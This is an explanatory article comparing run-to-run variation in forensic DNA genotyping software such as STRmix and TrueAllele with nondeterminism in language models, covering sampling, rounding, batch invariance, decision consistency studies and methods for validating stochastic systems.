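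The most striking disagreement in Buckleton and colleagues' paper concerns a mixture that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had built to mislead. It contained equal amounts of DNA from four people who shared so many alleles that it looked like a mixture of fewer. The test also included an invented person, whose profile combined alleles from different contributors. With three contributors assumed, the programs gave these LRs:

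| Person | STRmix | HMC program | EuroForMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First true contributor | 2,800 | 2,400 | 1.8 billion |
| Second true contributor | 2,100 | 41 | 2.4 billion |
| Invented person | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 million |

EuroForMix's maximum-likelihood mode fits each explanation separately. With the invented person included as a contributor, it estimated roughly equal shares for the three people. Without that person, it estimated shares of about two to one, with almost nothing from the third. Allowing the shares to differ between explanations makes it easier for a false suspect to fit. STRmix uses the same weights for both explanations. Buckleton and colleagues argue that this difference causes most of the large gaps between the programs for non-contributors, and that finding out which program is right requires tests on known samples rather than a comparison of the two.

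### One case, 24 or 1.2 million

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal drug case in California in which two programs favoured the same explanation to very different degrees. The defendant had asked for DNA tests on two drug packages. For one package, STRmix calculated that the DNA results were 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed DNA than if they had. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison.

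The gap could matter to a jury. Suppose the other evidence put the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of the defendant's DNA being on the package. STRmix's result would reduce those odds to about 4 to 1, and the lower TrueAllele figure to about 1 to 12,000.

Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, went through the results locus by locus. He traced the gap to the programs' models, their estimates of how much DNA each person had left, the thresholds for counting a peak, and an ad hoc rule that TrueAllele used at some loci. He concluded that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and that developers should test their programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

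TrueAllele's inventor and two colleagues replied in *Commentary on: Thompson WC* (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2024) that the programs had received different data. TrueAllele used 210 peaks at 21 loci, they wrote, while STRmix, with a threshold of 40 units, used 24 peaks at 14 loci. They then ran STRmix with other thresholds, and at 10 units it favoured exclusion by a factor of 4.8 million, close to TrueAllele's lower figure. They also said that TrueAllele's rule for the disputed loci came from a validation study. On STRmix's side, Kalafut and colleagues (2023) similarly wrote in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson* that the outputs become more similar when the inputs do. Thompson wanted separate results for two and three contributors, but they preferred to combine the possibilities into one result.

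The replies explain much of the gap, but they also support Thompson's broader point. In Perlin, Butt and Wilson's own test, lowering only the threshold, from 90 units to 20, raised STRmix's result from a factor of 3.35 to 30.5 million, or almost seven bans. They describe the pattern as more data giving more information, yet at 10 units, with 16 more peaks, the result was six times weaker than at 20. A lower threshold lets in noise as well as real alleles, so a laboratory cannot assume that the lowest threshold gives the best result.

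The two sides disagree even about how the case ended. Perlin, Butt and Wilson say that the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA and that the defendant pleaded guilty without a trial. Thompson's *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023) refers to a public trial and a conviction.

### When a factor of ten matters

Defenders of the software correctly argue that ordinary run-to-run variation makes no practical difference when the LR is very large. If a suspect is one of a million equally plausible people, an LR of a trillion gives odds of about a million to one that the suspect contributed. If a second run gave an LR a tenth as large, the odds would still be about 100,000 to one. Most laboratories report the lower end of STRmix's range, which also makes some allowance for the randomness of the walk.

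This allowance fails when the walk has not converged. A program that estimates its uncertainty from the steps it took cannot account for a genotype it never visited. If it wrongly reports zero as a result, lowering that figure does not correct the error.

The argument is also weak for LRs near 1, where a small change can reverse the direction of the evidence. If TrueAllele's results follow a bell curve with its standard deviation of 0.305 ban, a result that averages 1.5 would fall below 1 in about 28% of runs. Modest LRs already need caution because even a perfectly repeatable LR of a few hundred can be misleading. In Riman and colleagues' tests, STRmix gave an LR of 587 for one person who had not contributed to the sample.

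Small differences also matter near a cut-off. Some laboratories translate the LR into words for the jury, and a scale suggested by European forensic institutes changes from "moderately strong support" to "strong support" at 1,000. In Susik and Sbalzarini's benchmark, one true contributor's LR ranged from 969 to 1,068, a difference of about 10%. Nine runs fell in the stronger category and two in the weaker one. On the scale recommended by a US working group, all of these results would have been "moderate support". This was the only comparison in the benchmark whose wording changed, but the wording would change more often with a less precise program. If results varied as much as TrueAllele's, one that averages 2,000 would fall below 1,000 in about one run in six.

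Some institutions do not rely on low results because they are unstable. Buckleton and colleagues report that the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which uses EuroForMix, does not report LRs below 10,000 because they depend more on the model and its settings. German advisers recommend calling anything below a million inconclusive, partly because four programs had differed by a factor of up to 10,000 on the same samples. These rules keep the least stable results out of court, but they can also discard weak evidence that would help a defendant. The seed may also still determine whether a result near the cut-off falls above or below it.

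## Why does a language model answer the same case differently?

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. One different word early on can therefore lead to different reasons and a different decision. Random sampling and rounding can each change that word. An operator can usually turn off the sampling with one setting, but removing the effects of rounding makes the model slower.

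### Sampling, temperature and seeds

The pieces are called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the model gives a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The program then turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature *T*, the probability of a token with score *s* is

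e^(*s*/*T*) / Σ e^(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

where Σ means adding up over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by a small *T* widens the gaps between scores, which favours the leading token.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a benefits agency requires regular work. The model has written "The applicant's hours were" and gives "regular" a score of 11 and "irregular" a score of 10. If every other token is negligible, the probabilities are:

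| Temperature | "regular" | "irregular" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula does not work at temperature 0, so the program takes the token with the highest score. At temperature 1, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "regular" if the number is below 0.73. The same seed should produce the same numbers and therefore the same words.

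On a shared server, reusing the same seed may not be enough to reproduce an answer. Ordinary sampling routines can give a request a different random number when it runs alongside different requests. The probabilities can also shift slightly. If the random number is 0.725 and the probability of "regular" falls from 0.73 to 0.72, the model chooses a different word even with the same seed. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured such shifts in four models and found them largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1.

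Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers much more consistent. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and answering the same harmful request. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, this flip rate was 23.6% at temperature 1 and 5.1% at temperature 0.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

The remaining variation comes from rounding, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. A server with only one such sum to do splits it between two processors and calculates (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When it has four sums to do, it gives each processor whole sums and calculates each one as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*.

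In a variation on the benefits applicant example, "regular" and "irregular" have almost the same score. Each score is the sum of four parts, and the computer keeps three significant digits after every addition.

| Word | Parts | Added one by one | Added in pairs | Exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "regular" | 10.0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.12 |
| "irregular" | 10.1, −0.04, −0.04, −0.04 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 9.98 |

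Adding 0.04 to 10.0 gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0. If the computer adds the parts one by one, all three small parts are lost this way, and "irregular" wins. If it adds them in pairs, the last two make 0.08, which is enough to raise the total to 10.1, and "regular" wins.

At temperature 1, a lead of 0.1 would give the leading word a probability of only 52.5%. At temperature zero, the model always picks the leading word, so a tiny change in the scores can reverse the choice. If the model writes "regular", it will probably find that the applicant meets the work condition and approve the claim. If it writes "irregular", it will probably find that the condition is not met and refuse. Either letter would contain reasons that fit its conclusion, but no sign that the choice of word had been nearly even.

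Many models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which is about as coarse as rounding to three digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found that the smallest change in the lead between the top two tokens was 0.0625 in this format. The study also used a finer 16-bit format to compare running the same texts alone and in groups of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes happened where the lead was below 0.05, although only 4.3% of the steps had such a small lead.

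Even a rate of 0.19% per token adds up over a long answer. If each token diverged independently, a 10-token answer would have about a 2% chance of diverging, and a 500-token answer about 61%. This helps explain why *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the worst effects in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

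*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the order of addition changes. Servers process requests in batches because this is much faster. The size of a batch depends on traffic, and the software changes its order of addition to suit the size. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but when the company repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical. A server that received the same set of requests again would give the same answers, but a user controls only one of those requests, so an applicant's result could depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

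To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then switched to calculation routines that always add in the same order, whatever the size of the batch, which is a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers were then the same.

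An auditor can easily miss the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching did not affect one model's calculations when its input was exactly 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, in batches of eight, it shifted the lead at more than half of the steps. Someone who tested only 512-token files would wrongly conclude that the system always gave the same answer. Fu and colleagues suggest that auditors might instead estimate the risk from a single run by looking for tokens with middling probabilities, though the provider must reveal those probabilities.

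### The cost of identical answers

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they cannot use the fastest order of addition for each batch. In a Thinking Machines Lab test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a free program for running language models, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original routines. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable even above temperature zero.

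The 34% figure comes from a modest-sized model on a single graphics processor. Zhao and colleagues tested much larger models and found that batch-invariant routines could reduce a server's output by as much as 74%. The slowdown also affects everyone using the server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven requests together on SGLang. When only one of them needed a repeatable answer, total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

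The LLM-42 system avoids most of this slowdown by checking only the requests that need it. The server first drafts a few dozen tokens at normal speed. It then recalculates them in a block of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If a token differs, the system replaces it, discards the rest of the draft and continues from there. When it checked one request in eleven, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, within 3% of normal speed. More than half of the requests needed no corrections.

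CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size constant. It reads each request separately, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy entries, so the server always handles, for example, 256 entries at a time. Output was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant routines. CoRun would suit an agency that scores thousands of files overnight, but not a website that answers one applicant at a time, where almost all the work would go into dummy entries. With a single live request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant routines once the batch had more than 64 places.

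Another option is to keep more digits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changes in 32,640 steps with a 32-bit format, but it needed roughly twice the memory and computation. They also tried to train a small model to avoid near-ties by penalising it whenever its top two tokens had similar scores. On school mathematics problems, the number of changed tokens fell by 35%, from 197 to 128, and the share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points depending on the strength of the penalty. The remaining changes occurred at leads as large as before. Training therefore makes changes rarer but doesn't rule them out, so it is little help to someone who needs to reproduce a particular decision.

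An agency that runs its own model can now get identical answers to the same case, and doing so is not always expensive. An agency that rents a model can get them only if the provider offers a mode that produces them.

### How often the decision changes

*Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that answers worded differently often reach the same decision, while answers worded similarly can reach opposite ones. For example, "eligible" and "not eligible" differ by a single word. Studies that compare only the text of answers therefore provide little evidence of how often people would get a different result.

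*LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested language models on financial tasks at temperature zero, using a bank's credit decisions as an example of why consistency matters. Two small models always produced identical text, but the larger GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time. The paper concludes that larger models like this one would fail a regulator's audit however the bank configured them. But it did not show that credit decisions had changed. Thinking Machines Lab also got 1,000 identical answers from a model nearly twice as large after changing the routines the server used, so how a server runs a model seems to matter more than the model's size.

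Batching alone seldom changes a short answer. *Exact on Paper* (2026) sent the same test questions in a different order and measured how often answers switched between right and wrong. The rate was 0.32% for multiple-choice questions and 6.27% for hard mathematics problems, which need long solutions. With batch-invariant routines, it was zero for every test. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, studied whether small models refused harmful requests. An automatic scorer flagged 63 changes for review, but only 17 were real, which implied a rate of about 0.16%. Most of the others were the same refusal in different words.

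People who use commercial services encounter all the sources of variation at once. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked models which side should win in 500 cases that had split a US federal appeals court two to one. They sent each question 20 times at temperature zero, except to OpenAI's o1, which allowed only temperature 1 and answered 50 of the questions. The models date from 2024, so the results are not a guide to current products.

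More recent studies have tested models as graders. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), models judged whether answers met particular marking criteria, and in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), they judged which of two answers was better. Both studies included decision models, which return a probability for each permitted option instead of writing an explanation.

| Source | Question | Model | Runs per case | Cases whose answer changed |
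|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Who should win the appeal? | Claude 3.5 | 20 | 10.6% |
| | | GPT-4o | 20 | 43.0% |
| | | Gemini 1.5 | 20 | 50.4% |
| | | o1 | 20 | 28% |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Does the answer meet the criterion? | Jev, a decision model | 5 | 2.9% |
| | | Luna, a language model | 2 | 13.4% |
| *To Jev or Not to Jev* | Which answer is better? | Four decision models | 2 | 0% |
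| | | A fifth decision model | 2 | 4% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because more runs reveal more changes. Suppose a case gets its less common answer in 5% of runs. Two runs would disagree 9.5% of the time, five runs would include a disagreement 23% of the time, and 20 runs would include one 64% of the time. The legal questions were also unusually hard, since the judges themselves had disagreed. The lower figures from 2026 do not prove that newer models are more consistent. The zeros are also weak evidence, because each comes from only 50 cases.

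A few cases usually account for most of the changes in a model's answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two language models repeatedly at temperature 1 on 29 grading tasks. The average flip rate was about 14%, but many tasks never changed, while one had a flip rate of 56%, close to what a coin toss would produce. Every case on which Jev changed its verdict had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The rates that Ul Haq and colleagues found in hiring are also averages, taken over hundreds of CVs. The risk of getting a different decision is almost zero for an applicant far from the pass mark but may be large for one close to it.

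*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's repeated ratings averaged 91.8 for a finance job, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 65.8 for a fraud job, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If the scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is 65, the candidate for the fraud job would fail in about 38% of runs, while the candidate for the finance job would practically never fail.

A model can change its answer without making an obvious mistake. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model, and the expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the same arguments differently, for example on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. Someone who received only one of these answers could not have told from its reasoning that the model had also given the opposite one.

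### Changes that a fixed server cannot prevent

Repeatable arithmetic guarantees the same answer only if everything else stays the same. Zhao and colleagues list the conditions for CoRun: the same model, settings, hardware, software and division of work among processors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of graphics processors could change the answers.

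The model may also change without the user noticing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* sent its main requests to "jev-latest", a name for whichever version is newest, and did not record which version answered. A separate test on the same day recorded version 1.13.0 for every request, so the main results probably came from that version too. Someone who challenges a decision months later will rarely have such a test.

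A model that gives the same answer to identical requests may still give a different one when the wording or order changes. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés. When a model had to choose between two résumés, their order significantly affected which one it chose. Scoring each résumé individually avoids this problem, and scores also distinguished differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did.

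*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested eleven models on ten kinds of decision, altering details that should not affect the outcome, and pooled the results. Swapping names that suggested a person's background changed 2.2% of decisions on average, adding a cue from an authority changed 5.8%, and presenting the facts differently changed 5.0%. Authority cues changed 22.6% of decisions in finance but only 3.6% in lending, where swapping names changed none. *HALF* (2025) found larger effects in hiring, where altering demographic details changed between 9.1% of decisions (Claude 4) and 37% (a very small Llama model).

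Some of those changes may be ordinary run-to-run variation. A tester who changes a name and runs each version once cannot tell whether the name or the rerun made the difference. If 5% of decisions change on an unaltered rerun and 9% change with a new name, the name explains only part of the 9%. *Exact on Paper*, which tests technical shortcuts rather than name changes, controls for this variation by measuring how many answers change when the same requests arrive in a new order. It attributes only the changes beyond that baseline to the shortcuts.

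Even when a resume's presentation does affect a model's decision, the effect does not show which decision was wrong. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) points out that a new layout may correct a bad decision or spoil a good one. An applicant contesting a rejection can still use this effect as evidence that something other than their qualifications influenced the result.

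Agents, which are models that can use tools and take several steps on their own, have further causes of variation. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer support agent that handles refunds. Given the same message, it might ask a question in one run, check the account in another and pass the case to a human in a third. Each action changes what the agent sees next. Even with the same seed, runs can differ because someone edited a web page or updated an order in the database, or because a tool responded too late. To repeat such a run, the operator would need to have saved what every tool returned.

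### Two kinds of randomness

DNA software also samples at random, but its designers have stated that the sampling is meant to estimate the weight each possible genotype should get under a statistical model of the peaks. If one genotype gets a weight of 0.6 and another gets 0.4, the peaks are 1.5 times as probable under the first, assuming the model is right. The spread of weights within a run therefore describes uncertainty about the DNA sample. The differences between runs show how precisely the random walk has estimated the weights, and they shrink as the walk gets longer. Taking four times as many steps would halve the typical error if the steps were independent.

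A language model's probabilities describe which token should come next in a text, which need not match how likely an applicant is to qualify. In the first example, the probability of "irregular" was 27% at temperature 1, 12% at temperature 0.5 and zero at temperature 0, although the file and the scores had not changed. None of these is the probability that the applicant's hours were irregular. Running the model thousands of times at temperature 1 would estimate the 27% precisely, but that figure is only how often this model writes the word with these instructions and this setting. The variation caused by batching has even less to do with the applicant, because it depends on the server's traffic.

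The legal study shows that a model can be very consistent without being accurate. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 89.4% of the questions, yet its answers agreed with the courts only 52.9% of the time. Some disagreement is natural when judges are split, but the model's consistency clearly did not indicate that its answer matched the court's. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found the same pattern when three language models selected genes from experimental data. The models nearly always repeated their selections, but some selections shared no genes with the result of a standard statistical program.

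Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found only a weak tendency for different models to be unstable on the same questions. All three main models were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance, and the correlations between their stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18. Most of the instability was specific to the model, which would not be expected if it reflected the difficulty of the case. An answer that changes on a rerun is still a good reason for a person to review the file, but consistent answers don't justify skipping that review.

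The spread in DNA results can mislead too if the model does not fit the sample or the walk misses a plausible genotype. That happened with the mixtures C02 and H06. An analyst can look for a missed genotype with a longer walk, because the program has a defined target that the walk should approach. More runs of a language model give a better estimate of its usual answer, but that answer may be wrong.

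## How do you validate a system whose output varies?

Validating a stochastic system requires test cases with known answers, because reruns alone cannot show whether an answer is right. Testers also need to run each case several times to measure how often the system is wrong and whether it repeats the same mistakes.

### Designing the test

Testers should start by writing down which decision the system will make, because that determines which errors matter. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an employer, who may care most about not missing strong applicants or about keeping weak ones off the shortlist. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body formed by nine countries and the European Union.

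The testers then collect cases like those the system will handle. A random sample of real cases shows how the system performs in ordinary use, but it will contain few examples of rare types, so testers should add more of those and report those results separately. Each case needs a correct answer that does not depend on the system. For example, a DNA laboratory can mix samples from known people, and an agency can use files whose facts it has checked and to which its rules clearly apply.

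Evaluators should not report a system's performance on the same cases used to adjust it. As a rule of thumb, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests two to five cases for early experiments, 70% to 80% for adjusting the instructions and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final test, which evaluators should not look at beforehand. Riman and colleagues separated their data similarly in their DNA study, setting STRmix's peak-height parameters with 333 single-person samples and then testing the program on 428 mixtures.

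In the final test, testers should run the system exactly as its users will, including any rule for combining several runs. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of getting a case right on each run. Taking the majority answer from five independent runs raises this to 84%, and the chance that at least one of the five is right is 99.8%. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures, but an agency that runs each case once should expect 70%.

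### Errors that persist and errors that come and go

Suppose two systems each get 90% of 1,000 cases right. System C always fails on the same 100 cases. System D has a 10% chance of failing on any case in any run. After one run, nobody could tell them apart, because each has made about 100 mistakes. After five runs, C has failed on the same 100 cases every time, while there is almost certainly no case that D has failed on every time.

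C's operator can look for what the 100 cases have in common and send similar ones to a person. D's failures have nothing in common, but taking the majority of five runs would cut its error rate from 10% to 0.9%. This would not help C. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents and calls for several runs of every task. The researchers behind it used five.

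To measure the two kinds of variation, give a right answer a score of 1 and a wrong one a score of 0, and let *p* be the chance that the system gets a particular case right. As Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains, the total variance of the scores has two parts:

total variance = variance of *p* between cases + average of *p*(1 − *p*) within cases

Both systems have a total variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. All of C's variance is between cases, because *p* is always 1 or 0, while all of D's is within cases, because *p* is 0.9 in every case.

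Testers do not know *p* and must estimate it from a few runs. They can run each case *K* times, record the share *s* of those runs that were right, and average *s*(1 − *s*) over all the cases. Multiplying this average by *K*/(*K* − 1), which corrects for the small number of runs, gives the within-case part. Subtracting that from the total leaves the between-case part.

The split also shows what more runs can achieve. If *B* is the between-case variance, *W* the within-case variance and *N* the number of cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

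√(*B*/*N* + *W*/(*NK*))

With 100 cases and one run each, this is 3 percentage points for both systems. Five runs per case reduce it to 1.3 points for D but leave it at 3 points for C. A vendor that runs the same 100 cases fifty times may therefore report a very stable score that reveals little about the next 100 cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates accuracy on the test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not the second. An agency needs the second because its future applicants are not in the test set.

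Reruns are also a poor way to find errors when nobody knows the right answer. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested eight language models on 6,000 questions. When a model's main answer was wrong, a second, more random answer from the same model repeated the mistake 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the type of question. A model from another company repeated it 19% to 44% of the time. Even a stricter check, which accepted an answer only when the model, the same model with a different prompt, and another company's model all agreed, let through 16% of the errors. Comparing different models catches more errors than rerunning one, but it does not replace testing on cases with known answers.

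### How many cases and how many runs

The chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is, as before, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the true error rate. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because e⁻³ is about 5%. With 95% confidence, 300 tests without an error therefore show only that the error rate is below about 1%. Any errors that do occur raise the limit:

| Errors seen | Upper limit on the error rate | Limit for 1,000 tests |
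|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 0.30% |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 0.47% |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 0.63% |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1.05% |

The same formula gives the number of reruns needed to find an unusual result in one case. If an outcome occurs in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 59 runs is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or just over 95%. If it occurs in 1% of runs, reaching a 95% chance takes 299 runs. An applicant who wants to know whether a refusal was a fluke needs many runs of one file, while an agency that wants to know its overall error rate needs many different files.

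Testers cannot substitute repeated runs for distinct cases, or vice versa. Running 60 cases five times each does not produce 300 independent tests. If every error recurs whenever its case is rerun, the 300 runs amount to only 60 tests, and a perfect record would still be consistent with an error rate of 5%.

For a fixed number of runs, testing more cases usually gives a better estimate of average accuracy than repeating each case. Suppose the total variance is 0.09, half from differences between cases and half from differences between runs of the same case, and the testers can do 500 runs. Running 500 cases once gives a standard error of 1.3 points, while running 100 cases five times gives 2.3 points. But testers who run each case only once cannot tell lasting errors from occasional ones. A sensible compromise is to run many cases a few times, then rerun those near the pass mark at least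 59 times.

Related test cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) offers a correction for test questions that come in groups. Tests of DNA software have the same problem. Riman and colleagues used 428 mixtures, but all the DNA came from 22 people. A mutation that affects one person in 50 would have a 64% chance of being absent from all 22, in which case no number of mixtures made from their DNA would show how the software handles it.

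### TrueAllele's two error rates

In the *Anderson* appeal, the founder of the company that makes TrueAllele gave two different error rates. One was a false-positive rate of 0.005%, from the Virginia study. The other was for the defendant's own result, a likelihood ratio (LR) of 11.5 trillion, where he put the chance of error at about one in 146 trillion. The defendant objected that neither figure allowed for operators' mistakes or faults in the code. Bove, writing for the court, said that this objection was mostly speculation and that the low error rates favoured admitting the evidence.

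The larger figure comes from counting. Perlin and colleagues took the 101 genotypes that TrueAllele had inferred from evidence and matched to a person. They compared each one with 10,000 computer-generated profiles from each of three populations, 3,030,000 comparisons in all. The LR was above 1 in 133 of them, or 0.0044%:

| LR for a random profile | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100 |
| 10 to 100 | 28 |
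| 100 to 1,000 | 4 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 |

The highest LR was about 6,000. If the comparisons were independent, finding no LR above 10,000 would show that such results occur less than about once in a million comparisons. Supporting a rate of one in 146 trillion in the same way would have required about 440 trillion comparisons without an error, roughly 145 million times as many as the researchers made.

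The comparisons were not independent, because each reused one of the 101 genotypes. If an analyst had misjudged the number of contributors to one sample, the mistake would have affected all 30,000 comparisons with that genotype. The samples came from 72 criminal cases, and finding no such mistake in any of them would show only that fewer than about 4% of cases contain one.

The smaller figure must therefore come from theory. The court's opinion does not explain the expert's calculation, but a simple inequality gives a number of similar size. Let *f* be the share of the population with a particular genotype, and let *q* be the probability that TrueAllele gives that genotype after analyzing the peaks. A person with the genotype gets an LR of *q*/*f*. If this is at least *x*, then *f* is at most *q*/*x*. Adding up all such genotypes gives the chance that a random person gets an LR of *x* or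 more:

Pr(LR ≥ *x*) = Σ *f* ≤ Σ *q*/*x* ≤ 1/*x*

The last step holds because the probabilities *q* cannot add up to more than 1. In the earlier invented example, the suspect's genotype had a *q* of 37.5% and an *f* of 2%, so its LR was 18.75. Only 2% of people would get an LR that high, well below the limit of 1/18.75, or 5.3%. For an LR of 11.5 trillion, the limit is one in 11.5 trillion. The expert's figure is about one-thirteenth of that, which is possible because the inequality gives only an upper limit.

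This calculation assumes that the innocent person is unrelated to the real contributors, that the population frequencies remain correct when multiplied across all the loci, and that nobody contaminated or swapped a sample. Testing needs to establish that these assumptions hold. When they are false, the inequality can fail badly. The inequality allows at most one unrelated person in a million to get an LR of a million, but two of 100 siblings did in the simulation by Gill and colleagues.

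The inequality holds even if the program's probabilities are wrong. A program that ignored the chart and always assigned probability 1 to the contributor having some very rare genotype would give almost everyone an LR of zero, so it would produce almost no false positives on random profiles. A low false-positive rate in this kind of test is informative only if the program also identifies true contributors, which the Virginia cases could not establish.

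Random profiles also rarely reach the LRs that matter in court. *False donors and Importance sampling*, a set of slides on DNA software, points out that testing an LR of *x* takes at least *x* random profiles. The slides describe a shortcut, which is to draw genotypes according to the program's own weights and then scale down the count. If a genotype has a weight of 1 and a population frequency of 3%, each draw counts as 0.03 of a person. For one two-person mixture, 1,000 draws were equivalent to 1.12 × 10²¹ random profiles.

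The slides present this as validation "on the fly" for the exact sample in a case. It can reveal mistakes in the program's arithmetic, but it assumes that the population frequencies are correct and that no relatives are involved. The 10²¹ profiles exist only in the model, so they add no evidence about how the program performs on real people's profiles.

The result in *Anderson* had better support. The company ran five unaffiliated programs on the same profiles and got similar LRs, which makes it less likely that the number was a quirk of TrueAllele's model. That comparison could not detect a mistake made before the profiles reached the software. Perlin and colleagues themselves cite an error rate of 0.05% when two people read simple reference samples from one person. Most such mistakes would not create a false match, but ordinary human error is still far more common than one in 146 trillion.

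### Operational range

A system's operational range is the kinds of case for which testing has shown acceptable performance. An average error rate can hide large differences within that range, and it does not apply outside it. Riman and colleagues compared each of their mixtures with its true contributors and with an equal number of people who had not contributed:

| People in the mixture | Comparisons of each kind | STRmix: false inclusions | STRmix: false exclusions | EuroForMix: false inclusions | EuroForMix: false exclusions |
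|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 308 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 441 | 2 | 12 | 41 | 3 |
| 4 | 508 | 14 | 10 | 162 | 2 |

A false inclusion here is any likelihood ratio (LR) above 1 for a non-contributor, and most of these ratios were small. STRmix's false inclusion rate averaged 1.4%, but it was 0.3% for samples with DNA from two people and 2.8% for samples with DNA from four. EuroForMix's rate averaged 17% and ranged from 2% to 32%. A defendant whose sample contains DNA from four people should ask for the four-person rate, in the last row of the table, rather than the average.

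The amount of DNA also matters. STRmix's largest false LR, 587, came from a mixture of DNA from four people in equal shares, which totaled only 0.124 nanograms. The contributors the programs wrongly excluded had mostly left little DNA, often 63 picograms or less, which is roughly the amount in ten cells. Degraded DNA also caused both kinds of error.

Rare types of case need enough tests of their own. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 mixtures without an error, but only 20 of them are degraded four-person mixtures. Its overall error rate is probably below 0.3%, but its error rate for degraded four-person mixtures could be as high as 14%. Testing degraded mixtures and four-person mixtures separately would not solve this, because the combination may cause errors that neither causes alone. ASB 018, the American standard for validating these programs, covers how laboratories conduct such tests.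 Some courts have excluded results from outside the tested range.

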